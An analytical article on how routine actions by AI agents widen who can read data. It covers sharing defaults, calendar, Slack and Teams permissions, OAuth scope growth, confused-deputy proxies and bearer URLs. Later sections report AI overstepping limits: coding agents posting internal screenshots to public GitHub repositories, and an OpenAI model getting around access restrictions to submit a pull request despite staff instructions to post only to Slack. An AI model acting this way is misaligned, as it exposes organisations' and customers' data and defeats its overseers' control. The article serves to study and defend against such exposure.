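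Claroc's finding concerns the second of those steps. The sharing settings offered "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you", and the first was already selected in Claroc's test account. Both statements can be true, because an app was private before publication and opened to everyone if the user then clicked through without changing anything. Pressing "Publish" did not by itself show that a person wanted an audience, since "Only you" was one of the choices.

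Claroc tried sharing an app made with ChatGPT and found that the default there was "only me", which shows that a private default is practical. Claroc compared the two products' settings but not their users' behaviour, so the test doesn't show how many Grok users would have kept their apps private with the same default.

Claroc found 24 open apps made by employees of SpaceXSI and X, Musk's social network. They included a sales map covering 594 client accounts and an advertising proposal, marked confidential, to a US federal agency. SpaceXSI said that its employees' accounts default to "Only you". If that default was already in place when the employees published the apps, they must have chosen the open setting themselves, and the 24 cases would be evidence of poor judgement or misunderstanding, not of a bad default. If the company introduced the stricter default later, the cases would support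 Claroc's explanation. SpaceXSI's statement doesn't settle which came first. Claroc replied that the 24 apps were still open and that ordinary users still got the wider default.

Grok's account on X also called the press coverage "incorrect" because the feature belongs to the app builder on Grok's website, not to Grok Build, the name most reports used. The objection has some merit, since Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, uses that name for a command-line tool whose code xAI released in July. But the product's name doesn't affect how many apps Claroc could open.

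The Grok and Muse studies are evidence that when a service preselects a wide audience or builds links that strangers can find, much private material becomes public. Neither study found an agent exposing data on its own initiative. In the Grok study, people pressed "Publish", and in the Muse study, people asked for their conversations to be shared, although the agent then created the page. An agent could plausibly do worse than these users. A person publishing a Grok app could see the selected option and had to accept a warning, whereas a request that omits an optional parameter doesn't show the default at all.

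Claroc alerted SpaceXSI on 8 November and published its report two days later. SpaceXSI took down its own 24 apps, but according to Cybernews' *Grok's security blind spot exposed users and Musk's company secrets*, it had not taken down other users' apps, so Claroc began contacting the affected organisations itself. Claroc also proposed three changes: private access by default, less predictable addresses for shared apps, and a warning when an app connects to a database without requiring people to sign in. Less predictable addresses would help only if SpaceXSI also moved the random part out of the hostname.

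## Which everyday actions add readers or collaborators?

Inviting people to a meeting, posting a file in a chat channel or adding someone to a team can let people read material, and sometimes edit it, although each action has another obvious purpose. The request may name a guest or a channel, but a larger group often gains access.

### Calendar invitations

A program creates a Google Calendar event with a request like this one:

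```
POST /calendar/v3/calendars/primary/events?supportsAttachments=true
{
  "summary": "Redundancy planning, Leeds",
  "description": "Draft list of roles attached",
  "start": { "dateTime": "{start}" },
  "end": { "dateTime": "{end}" },
  "attendees": [ { "email": "{priya}" },
                 { "email": "{room-4}", "resource": true } ],
  "attachments": [ { "fileUrl": "{drive-file-link}" } ]
}
```

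A request to create a calendar event might list one person and one meeting room as attendees. According to Google's *Create events*, the event then appears on every attendee's main calendar. An optional `visibility` field controls who else can see the details. Without it, the event follows its calendar's default, according to Google's *Events* reference page.

If an attendee such as Priya has shared her calendar with other people, they can also see the details of an event with default visibility there, according to Google's *Change your event visibility settings*. The same applies to anyone with access to the room's calendar.

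Write A for the invited people, c₀ for the organiser's calendar and c₁ to cₙ for the calendars of the invited people and rooms. If R(c) is everyone who can see full event details on calendar c, the event's readers are

V = A ∪ R(c₀) ∪ R(c₁) ∪ … ∪ R(cₙ)

An organiser who schedules a meeting about redundancies controls only who can read her own calendar, where her colleagues might see only whether she is free or busy. If she invites Priya, who shares full calendar details with 12 people in her department, and books a room whose full booking details are visible to 200 employees, up to 212 people who weren't invited can read about the redundancies.

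An organisation's administrator sets the starting point for R. One of Google's options, "Share all information", opens people's main calendars to all their colleagues unless they change their own settings or mark an event as private. Switching to this option also affects existing calendars whose owners never customised them, so an event that an agent created last year could gain readers without anyone editing it.

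Setting `visibility` to `private` limits who can see an event's details, though perhaps less than a programmer would expect. According to Google's reference page, only attendees can view them, but its help page also includes people with permission to change events on the calendar, such as an assistant. Guests can also invite others unless the request sets `guestsCanInviteOthers` to false.

### Files attached to an event

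Attaching a Drive file to a Calendar event doesn't automatically let guests open it. According to Google's *Add attachments to your events*, if guests lack access, a user on the Calendar website must choose whether to share the file with anyone who has the link, share it with the guests, or save the event without sharing the file. The API request requires only the file's address, and the reference page lists no field for this choice. Guests can presumably see the file's title but not open it, as when a user saves the event without sharing the file.

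Everyone else who can see the event's details can also see the file's title. Those 212 people could learn a lot from a title like "Leeds redundancies, final". If the agent later gives access to anyone with the link, perhaps because a guest complained, those people could probably read the file too.

Some advice for programmers makes this more likely. *Add attachments to a calendar event*, a guide from Nylas, which sells a single API for several calendar services, recommends putting a file's link in the event description because that works the same way on Google, Microsoft and iCloud calendars. It suggests a public or signed URL. A signed URL is a bearer URL, meaning it contains its own credential, so anyone who can read the description can open the file while the URL remains valid. In an example from Nylas, Google also emails guests an invitation containing the link, and deleting the event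 would not remove the link from their inboxes.

Sharing meeting notes is a more visible step. With a work or school account, a user can create a notes document from an event. Calendar attaches the document, but the user still has to press "Share" in it. If the organiser starts from Google Docs instead, a pop-up offers "Share & attach". Google evidently treats attaching the notes and granting access to them as separate actions, even when one button does both.

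### Posting a file in Slack

Slack, a workplace chat service, divides an upload into three requests. The first reserves a place for the file, the second sends its content, and the third determines who can see it:

```
POST /api/files.completeUploadExternal
{
  "files": [ { "id": "{file-id}", "title": "Salary review" } ],
  "channel_id": "{channel-id}"
}
```

If the program omits `channel_id`, the file stays private, according to Slack's *files.completeUploadExternal method*. This default is safe, unlike GitHub's in the repository example. One request can share a file in up to 100 channels.

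Slack's reply is more useful than the one Microsoft documents for a file move. The example reply in Slack's *Working with files* includes the channel's name, `general`, and has `is_public` set to `true`. `public_url_shared` is `false`, so "public" apparently means open inside the workspace, not on the web. An agent can learn from this reply that it has posted to a public channel, but not how many people the post reaches.

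A program can also show a file in Slack that is stored elsewhere. It may supply a preview image, which Slack stores, and a text file that Slack uses to match searches. The original's permissions needn't change. But if an agent makes the preview from the first page of a confidential report and shares it in a channel, members can read that page even if they can't open the report.

### Channels and chats in Microsoft Teams

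According to Microsoft, Teams stores a file attached to a chat in the sender's OneDrive and a file attached to a channel in the team's SharePoint library. The two actions look alike to the person posting, but they give people access in different ways.

A file in a Teams channel inherits its access from the SharePoint site that stores it. Microsoft's *Overview of Teams and SharePoint integration* explains that a Microsoft 365 group holds the team's membership and gives those members access to the team's SharePoint site. This applies to standard channels, which every team member can use. Private and shared channels have their own sites and membership lists, and a shared channel can include people from outside the team.

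Team members get edit permission on their team's site by default, according to Kai-L (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum. An agent that posts a budget there "for information" may therefore let the whole team change it.

In a chat, Teams instead grants permission to the participants when someone shares the file. Berry College's *Ownership in Teams*, a support page for staff and students, explains that channel permissions update as people join or leave the team, but chat permissions stay the same unless the sender changes them. A person who leaves the chat can therefore keep access to its files.

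Deleting a chat message that shared a file may not remove access to the file. For the free version of Teams, Microsoft warns that everyone in the chat can still open the file through its OneDrive link. To remove access, the sender has to delete the file itself or change its permissions.

These automatic grants now extend to people outside the organisation. Microsoft's *Secure file and Loop sharing in external 1:1, group and meeting chats* (2025) announced that Teams would by default share attached files with a chat's external participants. Microsoft completed the change in late March 2026. Attaching a price list to a meeting chat that includes a customer now gives the customer access, although they may first have to agree to become a guest and pass an extra sign-in check. Pasting a link to the same file doesn't trigger the automatic sharing. Administrators can turn the feature off.

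Microsoft's notice covers the desktop and web versions of Teams. A program that sends a message through Microsoft Graph uses the `contentUrl` field to supply the address of a file already stored elsewhere. Microsoft's description of this format doesn't mention granting access to the file, so an agent probably has to arrange that itself.

### A link for the whole organisation

OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to Teams, shows what can go wrong at that point. Its tool call for posting a file contains roughly this:

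```
{
  "action": "upload-file",
  "channel": "msteams",
  "target": "conversation:{conversation-id}",
  "filePath": "salary-review.xlsx"
}
```

To send a file in Microsoft Teams, OpenClaw uploads it to a SharePoint site and creates a share link. According to OpenClaw's *Microsoft Teams message behavior*, a link sent to a channel works for everyone in the organisation. In a company of 4,000, posting a file to a channel of 15 therefore creates a link that 3,985 other people could use if they received it. All uploads go into the same folder on that site, so people who can read the folder may find files from conversations they never joined.

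When OpenClaw shares a file in a group chat, it creates a link that only the participants can use, so it needs permission to look up who they are. According to an older version of its documentation, this permission was optional, and without it OpenClaw created a link that anyone in the organisation could use. An administrator who withheld the permission as a precaution would have made the agent's files more widely available. According to the newer documentation, OpenClaw doesn't send the file if it can't look up the participants.

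People who use Teams without an agent may have a similar problem. *That File in Teams?* (Kaplan and Itach, 2026) reports that if an administrator sets SharePoint's default share link type to "Only people in your organization", every file uploaded through Teams gets an organisation-wide link, even one that someone sends only to themselves. An administrator could easily mistake that label for a restriction. Changing the setting later affects only new files, so the old links keep working.

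Kaplan and Itach work for Cyera, which sells data security products, and they say that Microsoft helped validate their findings. The findings seem to conflict with a product page where Microsoft states that chat files are shared only with the people in the conversation. The exposure is more serious if colleagues can find the files without the link. Kaplan and Itach write in one passage that an employee must discover or receive the link, but in another that any employee can find the files by searching SharePoint for "salary". They don't describe a test that would settle this. They also call the setting common but don't say how many organisations use it.

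### A channel that grows from 15 to 60 people

As with a shared folder, access granted to a group includes people who join later. Write M(t) for the members of a team at time t, and suppose that an agent posts a file to one of its standard channels at time t₀. The file's readers at any later time are

E(o, t) = D(o) ∪ M(t)

If the team has 15 members when the agent posts the file and 60 a year later, and nobody has left, the file has gained 45 readers without anyone sending another request about it. Those 45 people were not on any list the agent could have checked at the time, and some of them may not have worked for the company yet.

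Real teams also lose people. Suppose 5 of the original 15 leave and 50 others join, so the team again ends with 60 members. The table compares this channel with a group chat that has the same turnover, and with an organisation-wide link in a company whose 4,000 employees stay the same. In each case, nobody has any other access to the file.

| | Standard channel | Group chat | Organisation-wide link |
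|---|---|---|---|
| Could open the file when the agent posted it | 15 | 15 | 4,000, with the link |
| Can open it a year later | 60 | 15 | 4,000, with the link |
| Gained access | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost access | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the group chat, the 15 readers at the end are the original 15, including the 5 who left. A chat is therefore less likely than a channel to give access to unexpected newcomers, but more likely to leave it with people who should no longer have it.

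Slack's developer pages describe sharing a file with a channel rather than with its current members, so people who join later can presumably open older files too. In Teams, anyone in the organisation can join a public team without an invitation, so every employee is a potential reader from the start. Kaplan and Itach add that a public team's SharePoint site may give all employees edit access by default, even before they join the team.

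### Adding a person, a project or a repository

Adding someone to a team opens its existing files to that person, just as adding someone to a shared folder does. According to Microsoft, creating a team also creates a SharePoint site, a shared mailbox and calendar, a notebook and other resources. Suppose a user asks an agent to add Sam to a team so that he can join the conversation. If the standard channels hold 900 files that Sam couldn't read before, he can now read all of them, as well as whatever his colleagues add later, until someone removes him.

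Project tools can have the same effect if they let a task belong to two projects, p and q, and let the members of each project read its tasks. The task's readers are then

E(o) = D(o) ∪ E(p) ∪ E(q)

Adding a task to a project lets everyone in that project read the task's description, comments and attachments, and nobody loses access. Moving a code repository from a personal account into an organisation can expose it to every member, if the organisation gives members default access to all its repositories. The request must name the organisation, but it doesn't have to name the members who gain access.

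Adding members also complicates a remedy that Kolhe proposes for agents in shared channels. Before the agent fetches any data, the system would work out what everyone in the channel is allowed to see and limit the agent to that. This protects the salary data from a junior analyst who is already in the channel. But if the analyst joins a week later and can read the channel's history, they can see the agent's old answers, which may include that data.

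## When does a routine call hand out a token or lasting app access?

Apps can have access to files too, usually through an OAuth token, and they often keep that access long after the task that required it. An ordinary request to read or move a file doesn't create a token, but it can start a process that ends with a new one. It can also give an app that somebody connected years ago access to a new item.

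### How an app gets a token

Suppose an app called Minutes summarises documents before meetings and needs to read a user's Google Drive. The table follows the steps in Google's developer guide to OAuth.

| Step | What happens | Who makes a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer registers Minutes with Google and gets a client ID, which identifies the app | The developer |
| Request | Minutes sends the user's browser to Google with the scopes it wants | Nobody |
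| Consent | The user signs in, reads what Minutes wants and approves or cancels | The user |
| Issue | Google sends Minutes a code, which Minutes exchanges for an access token and often a refresh token | Nobody |
| Use | Minutes sends the access token with each request | Nobody |
| Renewal | The access token expires, and Minutes uses the refresh token to get another | Nobody |

The user makes a decision only at the consent step. According to Google's *How user authorization works*, the consent screen shows the app's name and logo, its privacy policy and terms of service, and the scopes. A scope usually covers a kind of access, such as reading Drive files, so the user may approve access to files that don't exist yet.

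Access tokens expire, but a refresh token lets the app continue without showing the consent screen again. Refresh tokens can also stop working, for example because of something the user does or an administrator's policy. Google allows only 100 refresh tokens per account for each client ID, and cancels the oldest without warning when an app goes over the limit.

A Google service account belongs to an app instead of a person, and Google doesn't require user consent for it. An agent using a service account can read whatever somebody has already made available to that account.

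The access token travels in a header, separately from the parameters:

```
GET /drive/v3/files/{file-id}
Authorization: Bearer {access-token}
```

Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. A reviewer who sees only the operation and its parameters can't tell what else the token would give access to.

### When a task asks for more access

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which Google's Drive server also uses. According to the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server rejects a request without a token, returning error code 401, and should state which scopes the request needs. The agent's software then opens a browser, where the user gives consent, and repeats the request with its new token. A request to summarize one document may therefore leave a standing connection between the agent and the file service.

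A token with too few scopes leads to a similar detour. Say the agent can read files but not write them, and the user asks it to save the summary. The server's refusal looks roughly like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="files:write"
```

The agent's software should then request a token that covers both its earlier scopes and the missing ones. If S is the set of scopes it has requested so far and C is the set in the refusal,

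S_new = S_old ∪ C

The rule keeps the agent from losing access it needs for other work, but it never removes a scope. Saving one summary leaves the agent with `files:read` and `files:write`. After a few months of varied tasks, its token may allow far more than the current task requires.

The user normally sees a consent screen each time the agent requests more scopes, but it appears in the middle of a task they want to finish. The server partly determines how much access the user is asked to grant. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with low-risk scopes and adding others when a task first needs them. It also lets a server request scopes the agent is likely to need soon. If the server's first refusal doesn't specify any scopes, the agent's software requests every scope the server lists.

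Some clients may not let users add a scope later. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a bug report on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, describes an error about missing scopes that gave the user no way to approve them during the session. The user apparently had to log out and go through consent again. This is a single report, but a client that works this way gives people a reason to approve every scope at the start.

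Where the service supports it, the agent's software can also request a refresh token by adding the `offline_access` scope. Under the protocol, servers should not require this scope, because no file or tool needs it. A reviewer who finds `offline_access` in a request therefore knows that the agent's software requested lasting access that the task did not require.

### New items and old apps

No consent screen appears when an agent creates an item inside something that an app can already read. Apps can inherit access much as people do. Write K(o) for the apps that can read item o, and K_direct(o) for those that somebody connected to the item itself. Under the additive rule,

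K(o) = K_direct(o) ∪ K(parent(o))

Notion, a service for shared notes and databases, calls an app's link to a workspace a connection. According to Notion, sharing a page with a connection also gives it access to all the page's child pages. Notion describes this access as inherited, so the connection most likely also gets access to child pages created later.

Suppose a company has connected a search tool and a reporting tool to its "HR" page in Notion, and a chatbot to the "Recruitment" page beneath it. An agent adds a page called "Concerns about candidates" under "Recruitment". All three apps can now read the new page, although no one decided that they should. Any app whose connection settings allow writing can also edit it.

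Notion's internal connections, which a team sets up for its own workspace, keep their access even if the person who added them leaves the company. Removing a departing employee's account therefore doesn't disconnect the apps they set up. Notion shows each connection and its access level in the page's Share menu, which a person might open but an agent working through the API would not.

A Notion personal access token gives users even less choice over which pages it can access. A user creates it in Notion's developer portal with "no OAuth flow and no page picker", according to Notion. The token acts as that user, so when a colleague shares another page with them, the token should be able to access it too.

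On GitHub, an organisation can install an app on all its repositories, presumably including those created later, or only on selected ones. Even if it selects specific repositories, GitHub automatically adds any repository the app creates to the app's selection. An agent running as a GitHub App could therefore create `salary-model` and keep access to it without anyone having selected it. Making the repository private would not block the apps installed on it.

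GitHub Apps use tokens that last only an hour. By default, each token gives access to every repository the installation can access, according to HexDocs' *GitHub.Apps*, a programming library reference that repeats GitHub's own description. The short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but the app can create another when the hour is up.

### Reused consent

Some Model Context Protocol servers are proxies that pass an agent's requests on to another service, such as a file service. Each agent app that connects to the proxy has its own ID with the proxy, but the proxy uses one fixed client ID with the file service.

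When a user first connects an agent app through the proxy, the file service shows its consent screen and may store a cookie in the browser to record the approval. If the cookie is there when another app connects through the same proxy, the file service receives the same client ID and skips the screen. Unless the proxy has its own consent step, the new app gets access even though the user approved only the first one.

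An attacker can exploit this by registering an app with the proxy and persuading the user to click a link. The user's browser supplies the old approval, and the attacker's app can gain access to the user's files. Security specialists call such a proxy a "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires such a proxy to get the user's consent for each app that registers automatically. According to the protocol's guide, the consent page must name the app, list the scopes and show where the tokens will go. The protocol's July 2026 version deprecated automatic registration but kept it for older systems, so proxies that still support it need this protection.

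Even a well-built proxy makes connections harder to trace. It uses its own token at the file service, separate from the tokens it accepts from agent apps, so a user who checks the file service's list of connected apps would probably see the proxy but not the agent apps behind it. To disconnect one agent app, the user would have to go to the proxy, because revoking the proxy's access at the file service would cut off every app that connects through it.

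### Agents that run on their maker's account

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, the person who builds an agent (the "maker", in Microsoft's terms) can connect a tool to it with their own credentials. According to Microsoft, the agent then uses those credentials no matter who is chatting with it, so users may be able to retrieve information that only the maker is allowed to see.

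Write U(g) for the users of agent g and m for its maker. If m can read file o, and the agent's tool can fetch it, the people who can get at its contents are

E(o) ∪ U(g)

For example, a payroll analyst might be one of 3 people who can read a set of salary files. She builds an agent to answer questions about pay dates, connects a file search tool using her own account, and publishes the agent to all 4,000 employees. Up to 4,000 people could now read each file through the agent, but the file's permission list still contains 3 names. The analyst may have told the agent to discuss only pay dates, but that instruction doesn't change what the tool can fetch.

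This can also make an ordinary file move riskier. In the earlier example, 41 people could read each of the twelve files after the move. If one of them has published an agent like the analyst's to the whole company, the move can expose the files to 4,000 people. Checking the permissions on both folders before the move would not reveal this wider exposure.

Administrators can now stop makers from using their own credentials. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced by the IT company itelio, the block has a general availability date of 25 August 2026 and is off by default. Turning it on immediately switches all agents in the affected environment, including those already published, to their users' credentials. Microsoft says users are then prompted to sign in, after which they can retry the tool with their own access.

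Microsoft warns that the block will cause agents that run on a schedule or in the background to fail, because no user is present to sign in. Organisations that depend on such agents have a reason to leave the block off, at least in the environments where those agents run.

It is less clear which credentials Copilot Studio selects by default. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that a tool's connection defaults to the creator's account. According to Microsoft's page, both kinds of credentials are enabled by default. This means makers may choose either kind, but it doesn't establish which one is preselected. If Maxwell-Stewart is right, a maker can share their access by leaving a setting unchanged, much as Grok's users could publish an app to everyone that way.

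### Download addresses that work without signing in

A credential can also arrive in the reply to a harmless request. Microsoft Graph's record of a file has a property called `@microsoft.graph.downloadUrl`. An agent can request it like this:

```
GET /drive/items/{item-id}?select=id,@microsoft.graph.downloadUrl
```

The reply contains a bearer URL:

```
{
  "id": "{item-id}",
  "@microsoft.graph.downloadUrl": "{download-address}"
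}
```

Anyone with this address can download the file without signing in. Microsoft says the address lasts one hour, but warns on its page about downloading files that such addresses might expire within minutes. The request only reads information and changes no permissions.

The exposure begins when the agent copies the reply somewhere else. If it pastes the whole record into a channel with 60 members, all 60 can download the file until the address expires and keep their copies afterwards. Anyone who reads the agent's log before then can do the same. Removing a person's permission on the file may not end their access immediately, because Microsoft warns that the address can continue to work.

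A program that downloads a file can receive one of these addresses without asking for it. Graph usually answers a download request by redirecting the program to the same kind of address, and many programs follow the redirect automatically, so a log that records redirects would contain the address. In May 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced a trial version of a request that returns a SharePoint file's content directly. Its stated purpose was to save network traffic, but a direct download also involves no redirect address that could leak.

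Many of these leaks will do no harm because the URL expires after an hour. Someone who finds it in a log the following week can't use it. Other bearer URLs can last for decades.

### The Microsoft link that exposed 38 terabytes

In 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published image-recognition models on GitHub. The models were in Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service, and the researchers shared a download link containing a Shared Access Signature (SAS) token, which is a signed credential inside a web address. The person who makes the token chooses what it gives access to, what its holder can do and when it expires.

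The cloud security company Wiz tried the link in 2023 and reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the token opened the entire storage account. The account held another 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

The token also let people change and delete files. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have replaced them with malicious versions and infected the computers of people who downloaded them. Wiz presents this attack as hypothetical.

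The original token was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October 2021 somebody changed the expiry date to 6 October 2051. The storage account remained open until Microsoft cancelled the token on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it and almost three years after the link first appeared on GitHub.

Anyone who inspected the storage account would have seen that it was private. A user's browser creates this kind of SAS token locally by signing it with the account's key, and Azure keeps no record of the token. An approval prompt attached to sharing requests would not appear, because signing the token sends no such request. To cancel a token, an administrator has to replace the account's key, which also disables every other token signed with it.

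Microsoft (2023) stated that the incident exposed no customer data and that the SAS feature had no vulnerability. Microsoft's scanning system had found the link but wrongly marked it as a false alarm, a fault the company then fixed. It also extended the detection it provides for GitHub's secret scanning, which looks for credentials in public code. The detection had flagged links to sensitive content such as private keys, and now also covers tokens with excessive permissions or distant expiry dates.

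Microsoft recommends that SAS links grant as little access as possible and last an hour or less. The renewed token was set to last 30 years. According to Wiz, Azure set no maximum lifetime for this kind of token, although tokens tied to a user's identity could last at most seven days. Wiz recommended keeping anything meant for outsiders in a separate storage account, so that a link with too much access would expose only public data.

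## Have agents exposed data this way in practice?

Agents have published company data while doing routine work, without anyone tricking them into it. The best-documented cases are in *PixelLeak*, a report the security company Glow published on 29 September 2026. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had put in public GitHub repositories. The developers had only asked for screenshots to show their colleagues, unlike the people who published Grok apps or shared Muse conversations, who knew they were sharing something.

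### Screenshots for reviewers

On GitHub, a developer proposes a change to a program by opening a pull request, which colleagues review before accepting it. If the change affects how a page looks, reviewers often want before-and-after screenshots. A developer using a browser can drag these into the pull request. Coding agents usually type commands instead, and until September 2026 GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, could only write text.

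The cases that Glow investigated went roughly like this:

1. A developer asked an agent to change part of an interface and show that the change worked.
2. The agent made the change and took screenshots.
3. It found that it couldn't attach them to the pull request in the company's private repository.
4. It put them in a public repository and linked to them from the pull request.

Reviewers then saw the pictures in the usual place. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* says the user was happy with the result and probably did not know what had happened.

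The images came from more than 300 organisations and were in more than 900 repositories. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* gives the exact number of organisations as 343. Glow doesn't name them, but says they include a frontier AI lab, one of the world's largest technology companies and a Fortune 500 travel company.

At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. Images from a financial services firm showed its internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client, and two screen recordings walked through the system the firm uses to move money.

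In 93 per cent of cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. A security team that checked only the company's GitHub organisation would have missed them. Glow also warns that security scanners read text but not the contents of images, and that images attached to a release (a packaged version of a program) don't appear in the repository's list of files.

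### Why the agent chose a public repository

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model. The test project was a version of Minesweeper in a private repository called `internal_sweeper`. The researchers asked the agent to change the header colour and wanted to see the result.

In its recorded reasoning, which Glow published, the agent said that pictures stored in a private repository would appear broken in the pull request, even to a reviewer with access. GitHub displays pictures in a pull request through an image proxy, a server that fetches each picture on the reader's behalf, and according to the agent, the proxy does this without signing in. The agent was also trying to keep everything except `index.html` out of the project's repository. It concluded that it had to host the pictures elsewhere and wrote, "so I created a new public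 repo".

The agent therefore knew the repository was public, and chose it because the proxy could read it. Its reasoning covers whether reviewers would see the pictures but not whether anyone else would. That omission hardly matters for a Minesweeper header, and a sensible person might have done the same. But Glow says agents reasoned similarly at many of the affected organisations, where the pictures showed unreleased products and customers' accounts.

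The agent also called this the "only way" to meet both requirements, which was probably wrong. pkg.go.dev's *gh-image* (2026) describes an add-on for `gh`, available by June, that uploads images the way GitHub's website does and keeps images on private repositories private. The add-on may have needed more access than the agent had, because the website's uploads rely on a signed-in browser session. The agent could also have told the developer that it couldn't attach the screenshots and left them on the laptop for the developer to add by hand.

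### What the commands showed

The developers' requests gave no hint of publication, but the agents' commands may have. According to GitHub's *gh repo create*, anyone who creates a repository with `gh` without going through its interactive questions has to give a name and choose `--public`, `--private` or `--internal`. An agent using this tool would send something like:

```
gh repo create pr-assets --public
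```

A person who read this command could foresee the exposure, so it belongs to the shallower level of concealment. Leaving out a setting shouldn't make the repository public here, whereas it could with the GitHub request that contained only a name. The command does omit the owner, so `gh` uses the account of whoever is signed in. That may be one reason so many of the repositories were in employees' personal accounts.

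The `--public` flag appears only when the agent creates the repository. Every later upload goes to a repository that is already public, so the command needs only the picture and its destination. In the additive formula, E(parent(o)) is now everyone on the internet. Glow's totals average about 14 images per repository, so for each repository a reviewer might have seen one command containing "public" and more than a dozen without it.

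Some agents used a tool that hid even the first step. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a small open-source program for posting screenshots from the command line. Glow found more than 100 public accounts that had leaked internal work through it, including accounts belonging to four employees of one payments company. The basic command is short:

```
gitshot after.png
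```

It doesn't mention a repository or an audience. According to the program's instructions, reproduced on Pkg Stats' *gitshot*, the destination depends on how the computer is set up. The program checks for these conditions in order:

| What gitshot finds on the computer | Where it puts the picture |
|---|---|
| An account address for Cloudinary, an image-hosting service | Cloudinary |
| A key for imgbb, another image host | imgbb |
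| `gh`, signed in to GitHub | A public repository called `gitshot-images`, which gitshot creates if necessary |
| None of these | catbox.moe, a file host that needs no account |

Most developers who use coding agents with GitHub are probably signed in to `gh`, so the third row likely applies to them. That case is the closest PixelLeak comes to exposure through an omitted setting. The default is gitshot's, not GitHub's, and a person reading the agent's command would notice it only if they knew gitshot.

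The instructions do include a privacy notice, which warns that the repository is public by default and tells people not to upload internal dashboards or private data that way. But gitshot also comes as a skill, a saved set of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. The developer installs it once and can then ask for a screenshot on the pull request. By then they may have forgotten the warning, if they ever read it.

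### One workaround becomes routine

Agents can also write skills for themselves. At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing review screenshots in early July 2026. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

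Someone who read the first agent's reasoning about the image proxy might have noticed the risk, but later agents could follow the saved skill without working out again why the pictures had to be public. The same skill could also be used on more sensitive data, since a method first used for a picture of a harmless button would work just as well for a billing screen.

On 1 September 2026, GitHub (2026) announced an option that removes the original obstacle. Version 2.99.0 of `gh` can upload pictures and videos directly to a pull request:

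```
gh pr comment 42 --attach ./before.png --attach ./after.png
```

The caller needs write access to the repository. Tom's Hardware reported after GitHub's announcement that command-line attachments weren't available for private repositories, but the announcement mentions an exception only for Enterprise Server. Pictures added this way to a private repository presumably stay private, as they do when uploaded through the website.

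The new option won't help an agent that has an older version of `gh` or a skill that still describes the workaround. It also doesn't affect pictures that are already public. Glow began notifying organisations on 9 September, more than a week after the release.

### How far the PixelLeak figures can be trusted

Glow sells software that protects employees' computers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. According to Mynavi News, Glow has not published how it found or counted the images, or said whether outsiders obtained them. No other organisation appears to have repeated the count, and the press reports rely on Glow for their figures.

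Without the method, it is hard to tell how Glow knew that an agent had uploaded a particular picture. Glow writes that each case it investigated began with a developer's request to an agent, but it is very unlikely to have interviewed the developers behind 13,000 images. Gitshot is meant for people as well as agents, so an agent didn't necessarily create every `gitshot-images` repository. Glow's count also includes "internal" images of every kind, and exposing a picture of a misaligned button does much less damage than exposing a customer's billing records.

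The laboratory test shows that a current agent can behave this way without an attacker. It covered one small project, so it can't establish how often agents do this. The 13,000 images can't either, because nobody knows how many screenshots agents handled correctly over the same period. The central finding is still fairly secure because the billing case, the saved skill and the agent's own explanation are consistent with each other, and the missing feature in `gh` gave agents an obvious reason to look for another method.

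### A result meant only for Slack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case inside the company involving an unreleased model that can work on one problem for very long periods. Staff had set it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement to the training method.

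OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. But the benchmark's instructions are to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model got around restrictions on outside access to submit its results that way, in the benchmark's public repository. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they ran into the same restrictions.

OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen and used the method. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic that another company was testing on the same benchmark. This is better evidence of harm than anything in PixelLeak, but only in that it shows outsiders read the material. The material described a way to train small models faster, and OpenAI doesn't report any leak of personal or customer data.

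Anyone who can view a repository can see the pull requests sent to it, so this exposure came from the destination's permissions. It was still less concealed than a move into a shared folder, because the speedrun is a public contest and the instruction to use only Slack ruled out GitHub, whatever the repository's permissions. Monitoring software with access to the instruction could have compared it with the destination.

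OpenAI doesn't establish why the model followed the benchmark's instructions over the staff's. The model may have treated them as the proper procedure for submitting a result, or lost track of what the staff had told it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained the new model to remember them better. It also paused internal access to the model after this and other incidents, and restored limited access once it had added monitoring.

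### When an outsider's text causes the exposure

PixelLeak and the speedrun are examples of unprompted exposure, in which an agent exposes data while doing its task and no outsider is trying to obtain it. In an induced exposure, an outsider plants text that the agent reads and follows as though it came from its user. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection.

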